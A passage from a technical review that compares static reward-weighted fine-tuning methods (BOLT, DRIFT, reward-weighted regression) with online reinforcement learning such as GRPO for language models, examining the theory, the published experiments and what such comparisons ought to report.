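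The number of rounds also determines which objective the policy optimises. Stopping after four rounds gives the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with the original reference at β = 0.147. Further rounds lower the effective temperature, and the policy approaches the optimum of plain expected reward. Huang and colleagues show that after t exact rounds, the expected reward is within β · log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is their average of 1/p. The bound grows with the logarithm of C, so it is only twice as large for a model with a 1% pass rate as for one with a 10% pass rate.

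In practice, each round fits its target only approximately, and the errors compound. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy still improves at nearly the same rate if the KL divergence from each fitted policy to its target is at most 1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT)), where T is the number of rounds. Under this condition, the policy also remains at least half as likely as the starting model to write a best response on most prompts. For C = 100 and four rounds, the limit is about 0.000004. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and no one could verify it for a large language model.

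### When online training loses the best answer

Training on fresh samples can still make the best responses very unlikely. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt where the starting model produces the best response at least a sixth of the time. REINFORCE, even with exact gradients, first makes that response extremely unlikely, although expected reward rises throughout. The number of steps it needs to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward, would find the best response within a handful of draws.

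Following the gradient of expected reward can at first make the best completion less likely. Suppose that each completion has its own adjustable score. The gradient changes completion y's score in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's mean reward, so a common completion's score moves faster than that of a rare one with the same reward. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, then B's score rises about four times as fast as C's, and C's probability falls at first. An exact Boltzmann round would raise C's probability, because the exponential weight depends only on the reward and C has the highest reward.

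A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because it has to be weak if the final policy is to be near-optimal, and a weak penalty takes effect only when the best response is already very rare. Resetting the reference to the latest policy allows a much stronger penalty, since each round only has to change the policy a little. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their model with fixed features, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets avoid the exponential delay.

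The construction works only with graded rewards. With a 0/1 verifier and a single prompt, expected reward is the pass rate, so the pass rate can't fall while expected reward rises, though the correct answers can still become less varied.

### Reward-weighted regression

A single fit with raw-reward weights, as in Refit, can fall short of the best policy. Repeating the fit on new samples drawn each time from the latest fitted policy gives reward-weighted regression. If each fit is exact, every round multiplies a completion's probability by its reward and renormalises, so after n rounds the policy is proportional to π_0 · r^n. In problems with several steps, the multiplier is the expected return after an action divided by the average return from the state where it is taken.

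Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that this process converges to a policy with the highest possible expected return, under these conditions:

- Every reward is strictly positive, and future rewards are discounted.
- The starting policy gives every action a positive probability density, which varies continuously with the action.
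- The sets of states and actions are compact (closed and bounded, in this setting), and rewards and transitions vary continuously over them.
- Each round solves its weighted fit exactly, with no neural network or other approximation.

With finitely many states and actions, the error shrinks at least geometrically, but convergence can be slower in continuous problems. A language model with a length limit has finitely many completions and gives each a positive probability, but it clearly fails the exactness condition. A 0/1 verifier also violates the requirement that rewards be positive. This is harmless on a single prompt with one-step rewards, because one exact round removes every failure. Štrupl and colleagues explain that, in general, zero rewards complicate the proof because an action can lose all its probability in one round and never regain it.

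Adding a constant makes the rewards positive but slows convergence. Starting from equal probabilities, the better of two completions with rewards of 1 and 2 passes 90% probability after 4 rounds. Adding 98 to both rewards raises that to 219 rounds. The constant changes the result of a single fit, but not the policy reached after unlimited exact rounds.

Exponentiating the rewards also makes them positive, but when rewards are random, it can change which policy training converges to. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 1, and a gamble earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe action has the higher mean reward, 1 against 2/3. But with weights of 3^r, the safe action's average weight is 3 and the gamble's is 11/3, so repeated rounds converge to the gamble. As with the tool that returns a useful result at random, averaging exponentials gives extra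 weight to occasional high rewards, and fresh samples do not correct that.

### Does resampling find rare successes sooner?

Shu and colleagues claim a further advantage for resampling. They compare drawing all the samples for a prompt from the starting model with drawing the same number in batches from successive exact rounds. They prove that resampling is more likely to produce at least one correct completion, because each exact round makes a correct completion more likely.

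In the 1% example, sixteen samples from the starting model have a 15% chance of including at least one success. The predicted chance rises to 99.5% if the sixteen samples are instead drawn in four batches of four from the policies in the four rounds above.

But an exact round requires information that the trainer doesn't have. If the correct completion has a probability of 1%, there is a 96% chance that the first four samples all fail. The exact update would still raise that probability to 5%, even though the batch contains no example of the correct completion. With 0/1 rewards, REINFORCE and GRPO give every completion in such a batch a weight of zero. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls this the zero-hit regime, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives its probability as (1 − p)^G for a group of G samples, each correct with probability p.

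If nothing carries over from other prompts, a batch in which every sample fails leaves the model unchanged. A run of 16 failures therefore comes entirely from the starting model, which fails on 99% of samples. The chance of such a run is 0.99^16, or 85%, however the trainer divides the samples into batches, so resampling does not raise the chance of a first success.

BOLT could lower the probability of a correct answer when every sample fails, because each sample then gets a weight of 1 and the model trains on its own wrong answers before generating the next batch. Penalising failures, for example with rewards of −1 and no baseline, produces an update from a failed batch, but the correct answer gains much probability only if the model already favours it over the wrong answers that weren't sampled.

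Shu and colleagues provide a correction for inexact rounds. From each round's exact success probability, they subtract the total variation distance between the exact policy and the actual one, which is the largest difference in the probability the two give to any set of completions. For example, the exact policy before round 3 passes 23% of the time. If every batch so far has failed and the actual policy still passes 1% of the time, the distance is 22 percentage points and the corrected probability is 1%. The same happens in every round, so the corrected bound is 15%, the same as for sampling once. The theorem is sound, but the early gain comes from its assumption that updates are exact.

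Resampling has an advantage after the first success. With a pass rate of 1%, either method takes an average of 100 samples to find that success. Suppose a trainer can draw 1,000 samples. A static file contains about 10 successes. If an online run finds its first success after 100 samples and the update raises the pass rate to 50%, the remaining 900 samples contain about 450 successes. These give a much better estimate of how to solve the problem, though many may resemble the first success.

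Prompts with no successes are common enough to concern people who train models. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and finds a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems where every sample fails. A weaker model fails more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing training signal from these problems lowers performance.

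### Help from other prompts

The other way to make a first success more likely is to learn from prompts the model can already solve. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a path-finding puzzle. Several branches lead out from the centre of a graph, and the model has to find the path to a given endpoint. The hard version has ten branches with ten nodes each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never sampled a correct answer to it in training.

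A variant of GRPO and three methods intended for sparse rewards all learned nothing from the hard puzzles alone. One of the three encourages at least one success among several attempts. The other two estimate the value of intermediate steps from how often their continuations succeed, so they also get little signal when none do. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a stronger model to score the steps for one of these two, about half of the steps received a signal, but the trained model still failed.

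They then replaced half of the training puzzles with graphs of five branches, each with five nodes. The same GRPO variant, with the same 0/1 reward, now solved about 85% of the hard puzzles. Training on the five-by-five puzzles alone was enough to solve about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the improvement didn't require any success on a hard puzzle during training.

Adding easier prompts helps only if they teach the model a skill it needs for the hard ones. When the easy prompts had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore both branches and then commit to an answer. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

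This experiment shows that transfer between prompts can produce the first successes on hard puzzles. It does not show that the transfer has to happen online, because Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately excluded supervised fine-tuning and so did not test whether a stored file of correct five-by-five solutions would have taught the same skill. If it did, a static method could also raise the pass rate on hard puzzles above zero, but it would need a second round of sampling to make use of the new successes.

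## Experiments that compare static weighted training with online reinforcement learning

Switching from online to static training changes the age and number of the samples, the weights in the loss and often the objective those weights are derived from. A difference in scores can be attributed to one of these changes only if the experiment holds the others fixed, and few published comparisons do. The most controlled comparisons use the same samples and change only the weights.

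### The same samples with different weights

Shu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own stored solutions. One run used BOLT's exponential weights and another used the raw rewards, as Refit does. BOLT scored 90.67% on GSM8K, compared with 89.23% for Refit. On MATH, a set of competition problems, BOLT scored 61.96% and Refit scored 58.36%. Because both runs used the same kind of samples, Shu and colleagues attribute the gap to BOLT's faithful target.

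The matching law does not support that reading. With a 0/1 verifier, raw-reward weights fit a policy that always passes, while the Boltzmann target sometimes fails. On a prompt that the reference policy solves 56% of the time, about the untrained model's average on MATH, the Boltzmann target passes 78% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. The two benchmarks measure only accuracy, so a perfect fit to BOLT's target could not score higher than a perfect fit to Refit's. The law implies that BOLT's policy will have the higher KL-regularised value, but not that it will answer more questions correctly.

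The two rules also differ in how much each prompt counts, which could explain the result. If one of a prompt's eight stored solutions is correct, Refit gives the prompt a total weight of 1. If seven are correct, the total is 7. BOLT divides by the estimate of Z, so the weights add up to 8 in both cases. At a low β, the lone correct solution gets a weight of about 8, and each of the seven gets about 1.1. BOLT therefore gives difficult problems much more weight than Refit does. Tong and colleagues also emphasized difficult problems, by sampling more solutions to them. BOLT's lead over Refit is also larger on MATH, where the untrained model fails more often.

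Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the exponential and the division by Z separately. A third run that divides raw rewards by each prompt's mean reward would show how much of the lead comes from the prompt factor.

The matching law suggests that BOLT's policy should stay closer to the starting model than Refit's. In a side experiment, Shu and colleagues tested the GSM8K-trained models on four unrelated benchmarks of common sense and reading comprehension. BOLT's scores moved up or down by an average of 0.45 points, compared with 0.82 for Refit, 0.81 for GRPO and 2.31 for ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. This fits the prediction, but the differences are small, each method had one run, and benchmark scores measure KL divergence only indirectly.

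Mu and colleagues also compared different weights on the same samples. For DRIFT, they sampled 16 conversations per problem from the reference policy at a decoding temperature of 1, allowed up to five attempts in each, and set β to 0.1. A conversation that succeeds on the first attempt then has 2.7 times the weight of one that succeeds on the second, and about 22,000 times the weight of one with five different wrong answers. In the comparison run, every conversation had a weight of 1.

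The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly within five attempts, averaged over three mathematical and three general benchmarks. UFO is an online reinforcement learning method for the same kind of conversation.

| Starting model | Untrained | Equal weights | DRIFT | UFO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.4% | 54.9% | 60.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
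| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 65.6% | 68.3% | 67.9% |

DRIFT beats equal weights on all three models, but the equal-weight run already uses partly filtered data. Both runs train on only the last turn of each conversation, so every answer they use from the first four turns is correct. The main difference is that the equal-weight run also learns from wrong fifth attempts, while DRIFT gives these almost no weight whenever another conversation about the same problem succeeds.

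So the experiment suggests that training on those wrong answers is harmful. It doesn't show that exponential weights are better than deleting the failed conversations, because Mu and colleagues did not test deletion on the same file. Their closest baseline, a version of STaR, allows only two turns and keeps only successful second attempts.

The experiments did vary the number of stored conversations per problem. With fewer conversations, more problems had only successes or only failures, so exponential weighting could not favour successes over failures on those problems. The weights became nearly equal, and performance fell towards that of the equal-weight run.

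In another comparison, weighting every turn of a conversation, as the KL-regularised objective requires, gave lower accuracy on MATH500 than training on the last turn alone. Limited coverage is a possible reason. If the only successful conversation about a problem succeeds on the third attempt, weighting every turn gives its two wrong answers the same large weight as the correct one. With unlimited samples, conversations that succeed on the first attempt would outweigh it, but a file of 16 conversations may not contain any.

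### Static runs against online runs

Experiments that compare a static method with an online one usually change the samples, weights and objective together. They can show whether the static method is good enough for some purpose, but not which part of it matters.

On Qwen3-8B, BOLT scored slightly higher than GRPO, with 90.67% against 90.01% on GSM8K and 61.96% against 61.37% on MATH. BOLT's lead on GSM8K is about nine of 1,319 test problems, and each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. These are single runs, so the result is best treated as a tie. BOLT would still be useful because it was faster, taking 6.79 hours on GSM8K to GRPO's 45.35, and 13.79 hours on MATH to GRPO's 55.68.

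The hours reported for BOLT may not include the time spent generating the stored solutions. Shu and colleagues say that BOLT saves optimisation time by moving generation and scoring out of the training loop. Generating eight short solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems is unlikely to take the 38 hours that separate the two methods on GSM8K, but the total should include that time.

The two methods may also have optimised different objectives. Shu and colleagues do not report BOLT's β or the strength of GRPO's KL penalty. If GRPO had a weaker penalty, or none, equal accuracy would not mean that the two methods had reached the same policy.

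Shu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and tested them at regular intervals. The next table gives each method's best score, followed by its final score. Iterated BOLT generates new solutions between rounds and uses the trained model as the reference for the next round.

| Model and test | GRPO | BOLT | Iterated BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 53.17, 53.17 | 54.44, 51.78 | 55.46, 54.24 |
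| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 90.01, 90.01 | 90.67, 90.67 | 91.69, 91.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 93.81, 93.23 | 95.12, 92.04 | 96.39, 94.37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HumanEval | 90.75, 90.39 | 92.39, 91.96 | 94.13, 94.13 |

Shu and colleagues compare the best scores, and BOLT leads GRPO in every row. But they pick each method's best checkpoint by its test score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. By the last checkpoint, BOLT is behind GRPO in two of the four rows. On GSM8K with Qwen3.5-9B, it has lost its entire gain over the untrained model, which scored 92.03%. The lead on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is fewer than three problems.

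The scores for Qwen3-8B look odd. After the first 1,000 steps, no method's score ever falls, and Refit scores exactly 88.76% at three consecutive checkpoints and exactly 89.23% at the next three. Scores from separate checkpoints rarely follow this pattern. Shu and colleagues may have recorded the best score so far at each checkpoint, in which case selection also raises the last scores in that row.

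A second BOLT run on Qwen3-0.6B, on a single GPU, gives some idea of how much results vary. At the four checkpoints it shares with the main run, the scores differ by 1.1 to 1.8 points, in both directions. BOLT's best-checkpoint lead over GRPO on this model is 1.3 points. Some of the variation may come from the runs' different batch sizes rather than from chance, but confirming a lead of this size still takes more than one run.

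DRIFT and UFO also score about the same overall. DRIFT scores 0.3 and 0.4 points higher on the Qwen models and 0.5 lower on Llama. On the mathematical benchmarks alone, DRIFT leads by 1.0 point on the smaller Qwen model and 1.3 on Llama. The mathematical benchmarks are the better test because the general ones are multiple-choice. GPQA, for example, gives four options per question, so a model that never repeated an answer would score 100% within five attempts without knowing any science. Both methods discourage repetition, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that UFO gains from guessing by elimination, particularly on Llama.

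The time comparison between DRIFT and UFO is more complete than the one for BOLT because it includes generation time for both methods. Over 200 training steps, allowing more turns added little to DRIFT's time but slowed UFO substantially.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) claim in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* that their offline method is more stable and efficient than GRPO. They began with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on 666,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528. They sampled eight answers from this model for each of 6,068 hard mathematics questions, at a temperature of 0.6 with top-k and top-p truncation, and used another model to check the answers. They then dropped every question whose answers were all correct or all wrong, along with correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens. That left 30,215 answers, about half of them correct.

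The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The loss is

L = −Σ_i R_i · g_i,

where g is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For an answer of n tokens, the gradient of g is (g/n) · ∇log π. Each update is therefore a weighted fine-tuning step with weight R · g/n, which is negative for wrong answers and changes with the model. The product q · w doesn't give the fitted policy in this case. But since g always lies between 0 and 1, the loss has a lower limit, unlike a log-likelihood with negative weights.

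Average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. The model's answers also became 36% and 53% longer, respectively. This is good evidence that one file of stored answers can improve a model that is already strong. But Lu and colleagues did not report an online run from the same starting model, so we can't tell whether GRPO would have been less stable or scored higher. They expect the best answers in the file to limit how much offline training can improve a model, and they recommend offline training for models that already perform well.

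Their practical case for static training is stronger and doesn't depend on reaching the online optimum. Machines that generate a fixed file don't have to wait for each other or for updated model weights. Researchers can also reuse the file to compare loss functions and learning rates, whereas an online method has to generate new samples for every setting.

### Stored samples against fresh ones

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of the samples' age in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They train reasoning models to write shorter solutions. At each step, the current model writes several solutions to each problem, and they apply ordinary fine-tuning to the correct ones that are within 3,500 tokens. In this report's terms, this is online training with a weight of 1 for the solutions they keep and 0 for the rest. It has no KL penalty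 and doesn't learn from failures.

For the comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same filter and loss but had the model generate enough data for 50 training steps at a time. The model made one pass through each of seven batches before generating the next. On a seven-billion-parameter model, training on fresh samples quickly shortened the solutions to MATH-500 problems without reducing accuracy. With stored samples, the solutions became only modestly shorter and accuracy fell substantially. A static run would have used even older samples, since this one refreshed its data six times.

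The loss of accuracy must come from how the network fits the samples and generalises from them, not from the target, because a model that fit the first stored batch's target exactly would already pass the training problems every time. Learning from current mistakes can't explain the result either, because the filter discards failures in both versions.

Samples that are 50 steps old are not always harmful, since OAPL beat GRPO with the same refresh interval. OAPL's least-squares loss penalises movement away from the sampler and lets the model learn from failures, while Zhao and colleagues' loss does neither. Since the tasks and models also differ, we can't say which of these features makes older samples usable.

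Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with ThinkPrune, which uses GRPO with a similar reward for short, correct solutions. Both methods train on fresh samples, so the comparison is mainly between their losses. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0/1 weights gave an average accuracy of 59.9% with 2,186 tokens per solution, while ThinkPrune gave 56.8% with 2,806. On the seven-billion-parameter model, 0/1 weights gave 72.8% with 2,454 tokens, while ThinkPrune gave 69.7% with 4,188. Each training step of their method took about half as long as a ThinkPrune step, partly because it didn't run a reference model.

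These comparisons suggest that fresh samples mattered more than GRPO's weighting. However, the task is easy for a filter, because the untrained models could already solve the problems and only needed to favour their shorter solutions. Average accuracy barely changed, going from 59.0% to 59.9% on the smaller model and from 73.3% to 72.8% on the larger.

Fresh sampling can also compound a small error in the sampler or the weights. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the decoding temperature from 1 to 0.6 or 0.3, the solutions became too short and accuracy fell, in some cases to the point of collapse. A low temperature sharpens the model's distribution once in a static run, but it does so again in every round when the model is repeatedly trained on its own new samples. For single-token answers and exact fits, five rounds at a temperature of 0.6 raise the original odds to the power (1/0.6)^5, or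 about 13. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes about 7,500 times as likely.

Dividing each solution's loss by its length has a similar effect, because it gives a solution of n tokens a weight of 1/n. A correct solution of 500 tokens then counts four times as much as one of 2,000. If the model fits these weights exactly in each of ten rounds, the preference for the shorter solution compounds to 4^10, or about a million. In the experiment, solution length and accuracy both fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Dividing every solution's loss by the longest length in the batch removed the preference and kept training stable.

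The iterated BOLT runs provide further evidence that fresh samples help. Their best scores are 1.0 to 1.7 points higher than those of static BOLT in all four rows of the earlier table, and their last scores are 1.0 to 2.5 points higher. But Shu and colleagues did not match the number of generated solutions between the static and iterated runs, and each new round also lowers the effective temperature. A static run at that lower temperature would separate the effect of temperature from the benefit of new samples.

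In a smaller test, Mu and colleagues matched the number of training steps. They trained for 100 steps, generated new conversations and trained for another 100, which raised the three-billion-parameter model's average score from 60.5% to 61.2%. This gain is much smaller than the damage that Zhao and colleagues saw from older samples, so the value of generating new samples seems to vary a lot between tasks and loss functions.

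### Too much training on one file

A trainer can also reuse samples from a static file too often. BOLT's scores on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-9B peak and then decline, and methods that give stored failures a negative weight can do much worse.

In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), Anand, Pachika and colleagues trained six code models on 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted to 609 programming problems. The sampler is therefore a population of human programmers, and the probability that it produces any given program is unknown. The reward ranged from 1 for a program that passes all tests to −1 for one that doesn't compile. Within groups of four programs, they subtracted the average reward of the other three from each program's reward, then subtracted the group mean of the results and divided by their standard deviation. The second adjustment cancels the effect of the first,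 so the weights are the same as GRPO's.

Training took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on a single GPU. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, performance rose by 48% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 15% for one with seven billion and 31% for a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion. But the smallest Qwen model reached its best score after four passes through the data and solved no problems by the seventh. The other models collapsed similarly when trained for too long.

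Anand and colleagues attribute the collapse to growing variance in the log-probabilities that the model gives to stored tokens. This variance stayed below 0.12 at low learning rates and exceeded 3,000 in two collapsed runs. But the growing variance may be a symptom of using the mean reward as the baseline on stored samples, which keeps pushing down the log-probabilities of incorrect programs. Arnal and colleagues saw training collapse with the same baseline.

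Lu and colleagues also gave negative weights to about half of their answers but didn't report a collapse. They made only about 3.4 passes through the data, used a much lower learning rate and chose a loss with a lower limit. Any of these choices could have helped prevent a collapse.

Anand and colleagues argue that human-written code is effectively on-policy for a language model because the model learned from similar code in pre-training. Their results suggest that this is true of some models at most. CodeLlama reached only 9% on MBPP, possibly, they suggest, because its pre-training data did not match the submitted programs. They compare their smallest model's improvement with published figures for two earlier reinforcement learning methods, CodeRL and PPOCoder. Those methods used a different starting model and training set, so the comparison does not test whether old programs can replace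 newly generated ones.

### Online training after static training

Mu and colleagues tested whether a static method that matches online training on a benchmark still leaves room for online training to improve the model. They replaced the second half of a 200-step DRIFT run with UFO, using the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average score was 62.5%, compared with 60.5% for DRIFT alone and 60.2% for UFO alone. The switch would not have helped if DRIFT had already reached the best policy that UFO could find, so the similar scores of DRIFT and UFO don't mean that they had learned the same things.

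The choice of static method also mattered. Running UFO after 100 steps of equal-weight fine-tuning gave an average of only about 58%. Compared with UFO alone, this combination scored higher on mathematics (50.1% against 48.5%) but lower on the general benchmarks (66.6% against 71.8%).

The checkpoint that scores higher after static training can score lower after online reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues continued training from DFT and ordinary fine-tuned checkpoints, DFT started ahead but gained less and finished behind. Loss of variety is a likely reason, because a model that gives similar answers every time produces more groups with identical rewards. If online training will follow, the score after that stage is therefore a better basis for comparing static methods.

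### What a replacement claim should report

Someone who claims that a static method reproduces KL-regularised reinforcement learning should report at least the following:

- **Sampler:** the exact model, its decoding settings, and every filter or cap on the stored completions. The probability of each completion under the sampler should be in the file, so that others can correct the weights.
- **Weights:** the full formula, including any clipping, negative values, division by length, normalisation within a prompt and dependence on the current model.
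- **Temperature:** β, the reward and the reference policy for the static method, and the corresponding KL penalty for the online one. If the method refreshes its reference, the number of rounds matters too.
- **Coverage:** the number of passing completions for each prompt, the share of prompts with none, and the effective sample size. Shu and colleagues say that their logs do not include direct measurements of these quantities.
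- **KL from the reference:** an estimate for both final policies, from new completions that each of them writes.
- **Regularised value:** the average of r − β · log(π/π_ref) over those completions, with the same reward, β and reference for both policies.

Researchers should also record generated tokens and generation time for both methods, repeat each run, and choose checkpoints using problems that aren't in the test set. They should tune both methods with similar effort, because a poorly tuned online run makes static training look better by comparison.

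Comparing BOLT and GRPO by regularised value could easily reverse their ranking. BOLT's lead of 0.66 percentage points on GSM8K equals 0.0066 in reward. At β = 0.1, this lead would disappear if BOLT's KL divergence from the reference were 0.066 higher than GRPO's. Over a 300-token solution, that is an average difference of about 0.0002 per token in the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference.
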